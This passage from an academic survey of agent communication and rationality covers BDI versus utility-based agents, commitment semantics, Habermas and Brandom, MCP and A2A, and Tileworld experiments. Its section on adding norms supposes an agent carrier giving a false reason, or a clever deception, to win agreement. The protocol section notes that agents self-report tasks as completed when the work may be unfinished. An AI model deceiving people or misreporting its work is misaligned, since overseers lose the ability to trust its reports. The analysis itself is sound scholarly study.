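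Cohen and Levesque's later work avoids the problem by treating every speech act as an attempt. Speakers are committed to being understood, and will probably repeat a request if the hearer seems not to have heard it, but they aren't committed to making the hearer comply. Kibble accepts that his objection doesn't apply to this account. FIPA makes a similar division. Kibble quotes Poslad's observation that senders must respect the feasibility preconditions, while receivers are free to act inconsistently with the sender's message.

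AgentSpeak lets a designer decide how much freedom the receiver has. An "achieve" message only creates an event, and the receiver's plans determine what happens next. In one of Vieira and colleagues' examples, an agent replies *agreedToDo* when it accepts a task, *finishedDoing* when it believes the task is complete, and *cannotDo* if it won't take the task on. If the task still seems to need doing after the agent has agreed, the requester sends *shouldHaveFinished* to put pressure on it. The requester can then distinguish between a lost message, a refusal and a delay.

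These replies save the hearer's autonomy, but they do not answer Kibble's broader point that each system needs something beyond the theory of planning to explain why speech usually works. Cohen and Levesque assume that the hearer is helpful, AgentSpeak uses a function that a programmer writes, and FIPA uses protocols. Kibble also notes that Cohen and Levesque provide no way for a hearer to challenge a request on specific grounds, or for a speaker to support it with reasons. If the carrier refuses to bring the pallet, the loader can only repeat the request or give up. A designer could add messages for objections and reasons, but would still have to decide what makes one reason better than another.

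### Message meaning in current protocols

Many of the agents that companies now connect to each other are built on language models, and the protocols they use hardly mention mental states. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models to tools and data. A server lists its tools, each with a name, a schema for its inputs and usually a description in ordinary language. The client calls a tool by name with inputs that fit the schema and gets back a result or an error. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" describing its skills, and another agent sends it a message containing text, files or structured data. If the message starts a longer task, the receiving agent reports the task's status, such as submitted, working, needing input, completed, failed or rejected. IBM's Agent Communication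 Protocol, which had similar aims, merged into A2A later in 2025.

The 2025 versions of MCP and A2A have no counterpart to FIPA's feasibility preconditions. They define message formats and the operations an agent can request, but not what a sender must believe or want. FIPA's language uses labels to distinguish informing from requesting, whereas a single A2A text message can do both, and the receiving model has to work out from the wording what the sender is doing. The protocols have brought back the interpretation problem that KQML's labels were meant to avoid, because language models handle it much better than the programs of the 1990s did.

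This makes compliance easier to check, because an outsider can see whether a call fits its schema, or whether a task has reached the status "completed", without knowing what either agent believes. But the receiving agent reports that status itself, and the work may still be unfinished or wrong. The labels that MCP servers put on their tools, such as a read-only label, can be unreliable in the same way. Under MCP's specification, clients must not trust these labels unless they trust the server, so someone still has to decide which servers to trust, a kind of decision that AgentSpeak handles with SocAcc.

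A2A also gives the receiving agent a standard way to refuse a task, by marking it as rejected. A2A has no separate message type for promising. If the loader asks for the pallet by noon and the carrier accepts the task, the loader can follow the task's status. The carrier's model may also write "I promise to be there by noon", but the protocol handles this as ordinary text, so it creates no obligation that the protocol could record or cancel.

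## The view that speakers must answer to others for what they say

A third view of language holds that being answerable to others for what one says is central to speaking. Someone who asserts something has to back it up if challenged, and someone who makes a promise has to keep it or be released from it. A2A has nowhere to record a promise, but someone who receives one usually takes it as more than evidence about what will happen. If a carrier promises to deliver a pallet and it doesn't come, the loader's owner can demand an explanation, and saying that delivery was never very likely would be a poor one. On this view, an agent that only works out which messages will have the best effects, or which ones fit its plans, lacks something essential to speech, however well it does either.

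### Kibble's argument

Kibble uses this view to criticise both utility-based and BDI agents. Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A full account of rationality has to cover choosing actions, explaining or predicting them, and assessing them against some standard, a requirement Kibble takes from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez.
2. The textbook specification of a utility-based agent covers choosing. It includes no ability to reflect on speech acts, whether the agent's own or other agents'.
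3. Explaining an action means attributing beliefs and desires to the agent, and according to the philosopher Donald Davidson, only language users have these.
4. Assessing an action means being able to ask the agent for reasons. The philosophers Robert Brandom and Jürgen Habermas hold that speakers commit themselves to giving reasons for what they say.
5. The social norms behind these commitments can't be reduced to reasoning about means and ends.
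6. BDI systems build language on top of agents that pursue goals, by treating speech as one more kind of action.
7. The resulting systems don't model successful communication, because each relies on something outside the theory to make it work.
8. BDI agents therefore fall short of full rationality.

Step 2 is correct that the specification doesn't include reflecting on speech acts, but that doesn't by itself show that a utility-based agent can't do it. Such an agent can play chess, which isn't in the specification either. The loader in Gmytrasiewicz's model already reasons about why the carrier sent a message, so the step is convincing only if "reflecting on speech acts" means giving and asking for reasons.

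Step 7 draws on one line of research, from Cohen and Perrault to FIPA, and leaves out probabilistic models of speakers. Brandom and Habermas also presuppose a background of shared norms. Kibble counts this in their favour, because they treat the norms as part of rationality instead of adding them to make communication work. But that doesn't show that agents built on their theories would communicate more successfully. Much of the argument therefore depends on step 5, which Kibble asserts with a reference to earlier work. In the positive proposal, Kibble only conjectures that Habermas comes closest to a full account.

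Kibble illustrates what machines lacked with Mitsuku, the most successful chatbot in the 2016 Loebner Prize, a conversation contest. A judge told it that a cat had tried to climb into a box but got stuck because it was too big, and asked what was too big. Mitsuku replied with a string of phrases defining "large". Current language models answer such questions easily and give reasons when asked, so the example no longer shows a limit of machines. It is less clear whether an agent that can give reasons on request is also bound by what it has said.

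### Does belief require language?

Davidson argues that nobody can have just one belief. Each belief depends on concepts and on inferences to other beliefs, and only a creature that uses language can show that it has such a network of beliefs. On this view, when a drone attacks a target, the desire to hit it belongs to the people who designed and operate the drone, not to the drone itself.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument. It concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case:

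- Anything with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
- Anything with beliefs has the concept of belief.
- Anything with the concept of belief has language.

Davidson's test for having the concept is whether a creature can be surprised, which requires it to notice that the world is not as it believed.

Roskies objects that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes both the second and the third premise true. One possible meaning is the understanding that other people can have false beliefs, which many psychologists think children develop at about four. If they are right, the second premise is false, because two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I want the green monkey!", and it is hard to deny that they want it. Some experiments suggest instead that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, in which case the third premise is false.

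Suppose instead that having the concept means only grasping the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. In 1992, the psychologist Karen Wynn tested infants as young as five months. She put a toy behind a screen, added a second toy, and lowered the screen to reveal either two toys or only one. The infants, who had no language, looked longer when there was only one, which suggests surprise.

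A defender of Davidson could reply that longer looking shows only that an expectation failed. The infant need not think of the expectation as a belief of its own that turned out to be false. But the defender could then no longer use surprise as a simple behavioural test, and would still have to explain why thinking about one's own beliefs should require language.

Nested models raise a similar difficulty. A level-1 loader assigns separate probabilities to where the pallet is and to what the carrier believes about it, so it can represent the carrier as mistaken. It could do this before Gmytrasiewicz added messages to the model. If these states count as beliefs about beliefs, the loader has them without language. If they don't count because they are only data structures, adding language wouldn't obviously turn them into beliefs. Step 3 is therefore a weak point in Kibble's argument. The rest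 of the argument does not need Davidson, because Brandom does not start from beliefs.

### Keeping score

Brandom once wrote, "I do not officially believe in belief". As Kibble describes it, Brandom's theory replaces beliefs and intentions with two kinds of public standing. A speaker who makes a claim takes on a *commitment* to it, which includes defending it if challenged. The speaker has an *entitlement* to the claim if there are good enough grounds for it. An entitled speaker also has a kind of authority, since others may rely on the speaker's word when they repeat the claim.

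Each participant keeps a scoreboard of everyone's commitments and entitlements. The table follows the loader's score for the carrier through a short dispute:

| Move | What the carrier is committed to | Is it entitled to "aisle 4 is blocked"? |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier claims that aisle 4 is blocked | Aisle 4 is blocked, and no robot can drive through it | Yes, by default |
| The loader objects that a forklift has just come out of the aisle | No change | Not until it answers |
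| The carrier answers that the forklift turned back at a spill, which its camera recorded at 10:40 | Adds the spill and the forklift's turning back | Yes, if the loader accepts the recording |
| The loader replies that a cleaner cleared the spill at 10:50 | No change | No |
| The carrier withdraws its claim | Only the spill and the forklift's turning back | It no longer makes the claim |

The carrier never mentioned other robots, but the loader holds it to whatever follows from its claim, whether or not the carrier acknowledges this. The scores can also differ between participants. If the carrier distrusts the cleaner, it may still score itself as entitled after the fourth move, and Brandom's theory has no official score that overrides its own. The score also doesn't depend on what the carrier believes. If the carrier had made up the spill, the loader would have scored it the same way until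 something exposed the lie.

The carrier starts out entitled to the claim because, on Brandom's account, doubts sometimes need justification too. Kibble discusses the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff's point that "Yesterday I was at home alone" is quite believable without proof. Kibble adds that a police officer could reasonably ask for more if a camera had filmed someone matching the speaker's description stealing rare jazz records at the time.

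Steinhoff also argues that a person can be justified in believing something without being able to justify it to anyone else. If aliens beamed someone to their planet and back without anybody noticing, that person would have excellent reason to believe in aliens. Kibble replies that the traveller should suspect a vivid dream unless there is independent evidence. Kibble may be right about aliens, but people have good reason to believe many ordinary things they can't prove, such as what they ate alone last Tuesday. The view can allow for this if it requires speakers to respond properly to serious grounds for doubt, rather than to be able to prove everything they believe.

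The theory also covers actions that involve no words. Parking at the side of the road may commit a driver to paying the council, and a carrier that switches on its left indicator has committed itself to turning left.

*Making "Reasons" Explicit* argues that Brandom is wrong to compare commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission, and that his notion of commitment may not be normative at all. The dispute over aisle 4 shows one difference. After the fourth move, the carrier is committed to a claim without being entitled to it, whereas in standard logics of obligation, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. If the objection is right, a scoreboard is closer to a record of who has claimed what, and on what grounds, which a program could keep without any special sense of duty.

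### Three ways to challenge an utterance

Habermas holds that a speaker implicitly makes three *validity claims* with each utterance, and that hearers can challenge any of them. The loader could challenge the carrier's announcement about the pallet in each way:

| Validity claim | What the speaker claims | A possible challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | What the speaker asserts is true, or, if the utterance isn't an assertion, what it takes for granted is true | That pallet left the warehouse yesterday |
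| Truthfulness | The speaker is sincere | The carrier only wants other robots to stay away from the dock |
| Appropriateness | The utterance fits the social norms that apply | The carrier has no authority to reserve dock 3 |

On this account, a rational speaker is able and willing to answer such challenges with evidence and argument, and aims for an agreement that both sides can accept for good reasons. This depends on a shared background of "institutions, roles, socioculturally habitualized forms of life". For example, the third challenge would make no sense without rules about who may reserve a dock.

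Habermas contrasts this *communicative* use of speech with a *strategic* one, in which the speaker tries to produce an effect that the hearer may not know about. A communicative speaker wants to reach an understanding and takes other people's claims as seriously as its own. Kibble relates the contrast to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not merely as means.

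By this standard, the speaker in Gmytrasiewicz's model always speaks strategically, because it chooses each message for its expected results. It may be honest to keep the hearer's trust, but only while it expects to benefit. A communicative speaker might send the same messages, so the loader couldn't tell from one delivery which kind of speaker it was dealing with. The loader would have a better chance of telling if the payoffs changed, for instance on the last day before the carrier moves to another warehouse.

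In later work, Habermas describes three "roots" of rationality, which concern knowledge, the choice of means to ends, and communication. He regards them as equally fundamental, so the ability to defend a claim is not just a useful skill for an agent pursuing its goals. Kibble suggests that the three roots could meet the three requirements in step 1, but leaves the details to future work.

### From claims to commitments

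Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* turns Habermas's three claims into definitions for messages between software agents. An outsider can't check whether an agent meets definitions based on beliefs and intentions, and Singh adds that language often works regardless of what anyone believes or intends. A raised hand at an auction counts as a bid even if the person didn't mean to bid, and clicking "submit" on a website can likewise authorise a credit card charge. Singh therefore defines a message by the public commitments it creates.

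Singh also claims that under existing theories, even someone who knew exactly how an agent was built could not uniquely determine its beliefs. This claim is too strong for AgentSpeak, where an agent's beliefs are whatever follows from its belief base. But the worry is reasonable for a market where different companies build agents differently.

C(x, y, p) means that agent x is committed to agent y that p. B stands for belief, I for intention and F for "eventually", and R picks out the course of events that actually happens. Singh's definitions of informing and promising are then:

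| Message from x to y | Objective claim | Subjective claim | Practical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| inform p | C(x, y, p): p is true | C(x, y, xBp): x believes p | x has reason to know p |
| promise p | C(x, y, RFp): p will come about | C(x, y, xIFp): x intends p to come about | x can make p happen |

The practical claims are commitments to the group in which the agents operate, rather than to y alone. A request works differently, because x can't commit y just by asking. It commits x only to the claim that y has agreed to accept such requests. If y hasn't agreed, y can refuse without breaking any commitment.

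These definitions do not clearly separate a forecast from a promise. Suppose the carrier informs the loader that the pallet will eventually reach dock 3. The content of the message is RFp, so the objective commitment is C(x, y, RFp), the same commitment that a promise to deliver the pallet would create. The formulas for the practical claims also match. Only the subjective claims differ, since one is about belief and the other is about intention. Singh accepts that subjective claims can't be used in open systems because others can't reliably check them.

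In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh draws the distinction that the table lacks. A *dialectical* commitment is to a claim about how things are or will be, and a *practical* commitment is to bring something about. The forecast creates a dialectical commitment and the promise a practical one. If the pallet hasn't arrived by noon, a carrier that forecast its arrival has to give up the claim, while a carrier that promised it has failed to do something it owed.

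Kibble's more basic objection is that Singh's 1999 language has no messages for challenging or justifying a claim. The loader can record that the carrier is committed to aisle 4 being blocked, but can't ask how the carrier knows. Singh has left out the argument about commitments, which is what Brandom and Habermas care about most.

### The pallet commitment from start to finish

Even without arguments, a record of commitments can settle questions about who owes what. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write a commitment as

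C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

Suppose the carrier promises the loader that the pallet will be at dock 3 by noon if the loader clears a space for it by eleven. The carrier is the debtor and the loader is the creditor. Clearing the space is the antecedent, or condition, and delivering the pallet is the consequent, or content. The debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes true.

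| What happens | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| The carrier makes the promise | Conditional |
| The loader clears the space by eleven | Detached: the carrier now owes the delivery outright |
| The pallet arrives by noon | Satisfied |
| The loader has cleared the space, but noon passes and there is no pallet | Violated |
| The carrier cancels after the loader has cleared the space | Violated |
| The carrier cancels before the loader has cleared the space | Terminated |
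| The loader releases the carrier | Terminated |
| Eleven passes and there is no space | Expired |

If the pallet arrives before the commitment has ended, the commitment is satisfied, even if the loader hasn't cleared a space yet. It doesn't matter who brings the pallet, so the carrier could get another robot to do it.

The table shows how a commitment differs from an intention. A BDI carrier with open-minded commitment can drop its intention to deliver when delivery is no longer one of its goals. But once the loader has cleared the space, only the loader can release the carrier from its commitment to deliver. If the carrier drops the intention and doesn't deliver, the record will show a violation, however good the carrier's reasons were.

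A commitment also doesn't depend on the debtor's goals when it is made. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It has a commitment to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some not to turn up, and compensates any it has to leave behind. In another example, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to stop her accepting another offer, and Alessia suspects as much. Neither believes that Bianca would supply the camera, yet the offer stands, and Alessia could complain if Bianca went back on it.

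The creditor is not always the person who benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, the merchant is the creditor. Penalties usually come from the organisation in which the agents operate. For example, eBay can penalise a seller who doesn't send the goods. The commitment itself includes no penalty, so the record can show that a seller broke a commitment even if eBay does nothing.

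An agent still has to connect its commitments to what it does. Telang and colleagues propose rules by which an agent adopts goals to meet its commitments, and makes commitments to get help with its goals. They prove that an agent's goals and commitments will become consistent, but only under assumptions that restrict the agents' autonomy. Without those assumptions, an agent may drop a goal or cancel a commitment at any time. The later *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) adds commitments to maintain a condition, which would cover a promise to keep dock 3 clear all morning.

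### Obligations inside the agent

A carrier that has promised a delivery by noon may be offered a more valuable job at eleven. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) presents a design for agents that face this kind of conflict. The design adds obligations to the beliefs, intentions and desires of a BDI agent, and ranks the four components. The name lists their initials, and other orders of the letters describe other types of agent.

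Each component contains rules of the form "if this, then that". The agent starts from its observations and applies its belief rules until no more apply. It then applies a rule from the next component in the ranking and returns to its belief rules to work out what follows. It can't apply a rule that contradicts a conclusion it has already reached, so higher-ranked components override lower-ranked ones when they conflict.

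In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference and wants a good hotel. It has an obligation not to spend too much, and believes that its secretary has already booked an expensive flight. A "social" agent of type BIOD considers its beliefs first, then its intentions, obligations and desires:

1. From its beliefs and intentions, it concludes that it is going to the conference on an expensive ticket.
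2. Its obligation adds that it must not spend too much.
3. Its belief rules now imply that it has to take a cheap hotel.
4. Its desire for a good hotel contradicts this, so the desire has no effect.

A "selfish" agent of type BIDO ranks desires above obligations. It chooses the good hotel first, so the obligation to save money has no effect on its choice.

Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent that ranked its desires above its beliefs would be engaging in wishful thinking. A social ranking does not guarantee that the agent keeps its promises. If a BIOD carrier already intends to take the more valuable job, it puts that intention ahead of its obligation to deliver the pallet unless something makes it reconsider, whereas a BOID carrier puts the obligation first.

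Some obligations depend on the agent's own decision. Broersen and colleagues discuss a case in which Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris, and can't do both. If he decides not to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. This duty arises only once he decides, but it should affect his decision, because failing to warn Bob might do more harm than skipping the task. A more complex version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions before selecting one. The 2001 design leaves the selection method open, and one suggestion is to attach gains and losses to the rules.

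BOID lets obligations affect the agent's choices, but it doesn't make the agent answerable to anyone. Other agents appear in the design only through the norms and commitments the agent has stored. If Bob asked Al why he had chosen Chris's task, nothing in the architecture would require Al to reply.

### Adding norms to an existing agent

Defenders of utility-based agents can argue that such agents need none of this machinery. The states of a commitment are easy to add to an MDP. Messages and deliveries move the pallet commitment from one state to another, and the designer attaches a penalty to "violated". Singh's own work supports this, since a program can convert a set of commitments into a finite state machine that even agents that can't reason logically can follow. The airline already treats compensation as a cost to weigh against extra ticket sales. The designer can also imitate a priority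 for obligations by making the penalty larger than any possible gain from a breach.

All of this is an extension, and Kibble would reply that it reduces a norm to a penalty that can be outweighed. Suppose breaking the promise carries a penalty of 3 and the better job is worth 6 more to the carrier than the delivery. The carrier then takes the job and accepts the penalty. It remains disputed whether the penalty captures what a promise is, but the model at least represents the carrier's obligation and how it can end.

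It is harder to design for cases where the loader asks the carrier to justify itself. A designer can add messages for challenges and reasons, and the carrier can choose its reply by expected utility. But it will give whichever reason is likely to have the best results, even a false one if that works better than admitting that the other job paid more. Rewarding the carrier for reaching agreement wouldn't solve this, because a clever enough deception might also produce agreement. For Habermas, a good answer must be one that the loader could accept on its merits, and the carrier must be ready to give up its position if it has no such answer. Including these requirements in the definition of rationality changes the standard by which people judge the agent.

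Another reply is that designers can add a store of commitments to an existing agent. They can, but how much redesign this involves depends on what the store does. Singh's definitions govern what agents do in public and leave their construction to their designers. A utility-based agent could comply with them by treating its commitments as further states. Telang and colleagues' rules for connecting commitments to goals, and the ranking in BOID, add components with their own rules, so they are redesigns by the definitions used here. Brandom's scoreboards would be an extension if the agent only used them to predict what others will accept, and a redesign if they had their own rules for what it may claim. Habermas's theory requires a new standard of rational action, as does Kibble's argument insofar as it relies on that theory.

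Davidson's claim is different because it concerns the order in which a designer can build an agent's abilities. If he were right, nobody could give an agent beliefs before language, as BDI designers set out to do. The evidence from infants makes his claim hard to accept, but it doesn't count against Habermas's standard, since a five-month-old who expects two toys can't yet defend that expectation to anyone.

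## Is an intention more than part of an optimal policy?

An optimal policy specifies what the carrier will do in every state, including whether it will give up a delivery for a better job. If the carrier's intentions are just parts of that policy, a utility-based agent already has intentions, and storing them separately is only a programming convenience. If they are something more, the agent lacks a component. Several researchers have tried to answer this question by translating between belief-desire-intention agents and utility-based agents.

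### From a decision tree to an intention

*Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, a second 1991 paper by Rao and Georgeff, begins with a decision tree, a diagram with decision nodes, where the agent picks an action; chance nodes, where something outside its control happens; and endpoints with payoffs. Their example is Phil, a politician who is sure to keep his seat in the House of Representatives if he runs again. He could run for the Senate instead, but he might lose. Before deciding, he can hold an opinion poll, which has a 42% chance of favouring the switch. His payoffs are 200 for a House seat, 300 for a Senate seat and 100 for losing the Senate race.

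The translation removes the chance nodes one at a time. For each thing that could happen at a chance node, it makes a copy of the tree in which that thing does happen. When no chance nodes remain, each copy contains only Phil's choices and their payoffs, and it becomes a possible world in Rao and Georgeff's logic. Its probability is the product of the chances of everything fixed in it. Suppose Phil would win the Senate seat 60% of the time after a favourable poll and 20% of the time after an unfavourable one. The four worlds are then:

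| Poll | Senate race | Probability | Payoff for standing for the House | Payoff for standing for the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | Phil would win | 0.252 | 200 | 300 |
| In favour | Phil would lose | 0.168 | 200 | 100 |
| Against | Phil would win | 0.116 | 200 | 300 |
| Against | Phil would lose | 0.464 | 200 | 100 |

Phil next applies a decision rule and removes the branches it rejects. The pruned worlds are his intention-accessible worlds. Suppose he maximises expected value. After a favourable poll, the Senate race is worth 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 = 220, so he should switch. After an unfavourable one it is worth 140, so he should stay. He therefore intends to hold the poll, to stand for the Senate if it favours the switch, and to stand for the House if it doesn't. Under maximin, a more cautious rule that selects the action with the best worst case, he unconditionally intends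 to stand for the House. Rao and Georgeff prove that every intention-accessible world has a branch on which the agent carries out the course of action the rule selects.

This favours the view that an intention is only part of an optimal policy, because an intention here is what remains of the tree after the choice. But Rao and Georgeff also describe intentions that come before the tree. Phil may have considered these options only because he already intended to become rich and famous. If he had already intended to stand for the Senate, his tree would have had no branch for the House. The translation starts from a finished tree, so it doesn't derive this role of limiting options from the decision rule. An agent with unlimited time could consider every option and wouldn't need intentions for this role, so the argument for it depends on Bratman's point about limited resources.

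### Plans that obey a policy

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, extend the comparison to whole MDPs. They describe the two kinds of agent by two lists:

MDP agent: ⟨S, A, T, R, P, Π⟩

BDI agent: ⟨S, A, T, B, D, I, Del, M⟩

Both agents have the same states S, actions A and transition function T. The MDP agent also has rewards R, a probability distribution P over states, and policies Π. The BDI agent has beliefs B, desires D and intentions I, a deliberation component Del that selects intentions, and a means-ends component M that builds plans. Simari and Parsons treat P and B as both serving to identify the state the agent is in. They set rewards and desires aside, since these matter only as steps towards policies and intentions, which leaves the relation between those two.

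For them, an intention is a state that the agent has committed itself to bringing about. An *i-plan* is a sequence of actions for getting there from a particular state. An i-plan with actions ψ₁, …, ψₚ, which the agent expects to take it through states s₀, …, sₚ, *obeys* a policy π if

π(sᵢ₋₁) = ψᵢ for every i from 1 to p.

In other words, the policy gives the same action as the plan in every state where the plan has the agent act. The policy then *conforms* to the plan. Simari and Parsons state four propositions:

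| | Setting | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent knows its state, and actions always work | Del picks the intention with the highest reward, and M the plan with the highest reward | Every i-plan obeys the optimal policy |
| 2 | The agent knows its state, but actions can have unexpected results | Del and M both maximise expected utility | The same |
| 3 | The agent is unsure of its state | As in 2, with belief states in place of states | The same |
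| 4 | The agent has a set of i-plans | The plans have an order | An algorithm produces a policy that conforms to them |

The first three also require both agents to break ties in the same way. Their proofs are short because a BDI agent that is assumed always to select the best goal and the best way of reaching it can hardly differ from an agent that always selects the best action. The assumption about Del is especially strong, because Del has to choose the best goal before M has worked out what reaching it would take or how likely it is to succeed. Simari and Parsons give this as the reason why BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

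Proposition 2 also depends on how M values a plan. Suppose the carrier can either take a slow route that is sure to earn 7 or drive to a crossing where the left or the right aisle will be open, with equal chances. Taking the open aisle earns 10. The optimal policy is to go to the crossing and then take whichever aisle is open. But an i-plan is a fixed sequence. "Crossing, then left" succeeds half the time, so it is worth only 5, and the best fixed sequence is the slow route, which doesn't obey the optimal policy. The proposition holds only if M also accounts for what the carrier would do after a surprise, and working that out for every surprise amounts to solving the MDP.

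### Translating in both directions

Simari and Parsons provide an algorithm for each direction. The first, policyToIplan, extracts a plan from a policy. It starts at the agent's present state and follows the policy, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until it reaches a state with a higher value than its neighbours. That state is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the i-plan. For instance, if the agent starts in state S18, and the policy gives action a3 there and a2 in S23 before reaching such a state at S28, then the agent intends S28 and its i-plan is ⟨a3, a2⟩. The algorithm also works with policies that aren't optimal.

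The second algorithm, iplanToPolicy, marks the planned path with rising values. In the example, the agent is in S18 and plans to reach S25 by way of S15:

| State | Planned action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S18 | a2 | 1 |
| S15 | a1 | 2 |
| S25 | None (the goal) | 3 |
| All others | None | 0 |

An agent that always moves towards higher values will follow the plan, but at first it has no guidance in the other states. Value iteration then spreads the values outwards. If each step reduces the value by a tenth, a state one step from S15 with no better neighbour gets 1.8, and a state one step further out gets 1.62. The agent can act before this process finishes. If something pushes it off the path, at worst it will take the shortest way back, even though a better route to the goal may exist.

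With several plans, the count continues from one plan to the next, and the algorithm multiplies each number by the utility of its plan. But two plans may require different actions in the same state, and a policy cannot conform to both because it gives only one action per state. A carrier that plans to visit dock 3 and then dock 5 might pass the same junction twice and have to turn a different way each time. The designer can solve this by including the carrier's current plan in the state. The policy then works only because one of its inputs is a stored intention.

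The resulting policy may also stop matching what the BDI agent does if the agent changes its mind. To cover every case, the designer would have to run the agent's deliberation and planning in every state and record the action it chose. Simari and Parsons point out that this would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly, and they describe their mappings as "of theoretical rather than practical value". The mappings also cover a single agent that neither sends nor receives messages, so they apply to the carrier's route but not to its announcement.

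### Bold and cautious agents

Much of the evidence on how well agents do when their deliberation isn't optimal comes from Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. In the original version, an agent pushes tiles into holes to score points. Most later researchers left out the tiles, so the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. New holes keep appearing, so an agent on its way to one hole may do better by switching to another.

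Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents that reconsidered their plans at different intervals. A bold agent finished its plan before reconsidering, a cautious agent reconsidered at every step, and others waited a fixed number of steps. Bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on reconsidering, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. The designer had to choose the interval in advance, so an agent couldn't adjust it if its surroundings changed more quickly than expected.

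Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide for itself. They used a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats thinking as an action with its own estimated value. At each step, the agent compares the value of carrying on with the estimated value of deliberating, and does whichever is worth more. In Tileworld, the comparison becomes a simple rule. The agent reconsiders if

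distance to its chosen hole > average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes.

Suppose the average distance is 10 squares and the agent's hole is 8 squares away. If one new hole has probably appeared since the agent last deliberated, the right-hand side is 10 and the agent carries on. If two have probably appeared, the right-hand side is 5 and the agent reconsiders. An agent 3 squares from its hole would carry on in both cases.

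Schut and Wooldridge tested this adaptive agent against bold and cautious ones on a 20 × 20 grid, in 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 steps, and measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of change of about 28 and lost to it above that. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell most, because it made a new plan after every move. The adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one in this case, but made far fewer moves.

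The adaptive agent had an advantage, because Schut and Wooldridge told it how often holes appeared and kept this rate fixed within each environment. Its results still suggest that an agent can use an estimate of expected utility to manage its intentions. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent needs intentions, because all three agents had them. The cautious agent came closest to having none, and it did poorly when planning was slow, as Bratman's argument would lead us to expect.

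### What should prompt an agent to reconsider?

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani (2024) argues that this kind of rule misdescribes what the agent is doing. Like Bratman and his colleagues, Cariani requires the check on whether to reconsider to use fewer resources than deliberating. The check must therefore sometimes be wrong, because a less demanding check that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

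Pollack and Ringuette's original agent used a check that took very little computation. It reconsidered when a new hole was worth more points than its current one by a set margin. This fails when points aren't all that matters. An agent that wants to reach a target score as soon as possible, and is only a few points short, may do better with a small hole nearby than with a large one far away. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would fix this, but deliberation consists of making that comparison, so the check would save almost no computation.

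Schut and Wooldridge use rough estimates so that the check takes little computation. Cariani doubts that these are good estimates of the value of deliberating, because they leave out many relevant facts, such as how close the new holes are. Cariani's main objection is that the agent only compares a few facts about the grid and responds to them, without reasoning about its own reasoning. Any decision about whether to think counts as reasoning about reasoning in a loose sense, but calling it that doesn't settle how to make the decision, and is no reason to model it on ordinary deliberation, which compares expected values.

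Cariani proposes a different check. What makes an option desirable usually depends on several factors, some of which the agent can know at almost no cost. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one such factor dᵢ,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ,

where τᵢ is a threshold for that factor. The comparison applies only to options that answer the same question. A new job competes with the job the carrier is doing now, but not with its plan to recharge at three o'clock.

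Suppose the carrier's current delivery pays 5 and the dock is 60 metres away, and the carrier's thresholds are 5 for pay and 40 metres for distance. A new job that pays 11 makes the carrier deliberate, though it may still reject the job after working out how long it would take. But the carrier would ignore a job that pays 9 and is 30 metres away, even though it is better on both counts, because neither difference exceeds its threshold. Lower thresholds would make the carrier consider this job, but would also make it deliberate more often. Rosie, the repair robot, faced the same trade-off. Cariani has not yet tested the proposal in simulations, so it is unclear whether it would perform better than the rule it is meant to replace. That rule's success in Tileworld doesn't depend on whether it counts as reasoning about reasoning.

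The two proposals differ on what a utility-based agent would have to add. If thinking is another action with an expected utility, an optimal policy could in principle specify when to think, and commitment to a plan would follow from that policy. Cariani's thresholds are instead a separate component with its own rules. A designer might justify these rules by their good results on average, even if the agent never calculates those results.

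### Small worlds and large ones

None of these experiments compared BDI agents with the best possible performance. Simari and Parsons (2004), in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to do this by treating Tileworld as an MDP. On an n × n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not have a hole, so the number of states is n² × 2^(n²):

| Grid | States |
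|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 7 × 7 | About 10¹⁶ |
| 20 × 20 | About 10¹²³ |

The largest grid they could solve exactly was 4 × 4, so they used approximations for larger ones. One type of agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. With one hole, this reduces the 7 × 7 grid to 2,401 states. Another type used a 7 × 7 window made of four overlapping 4 × 4 grids, and followed whichever of the four exact solutions had the highest expected value.

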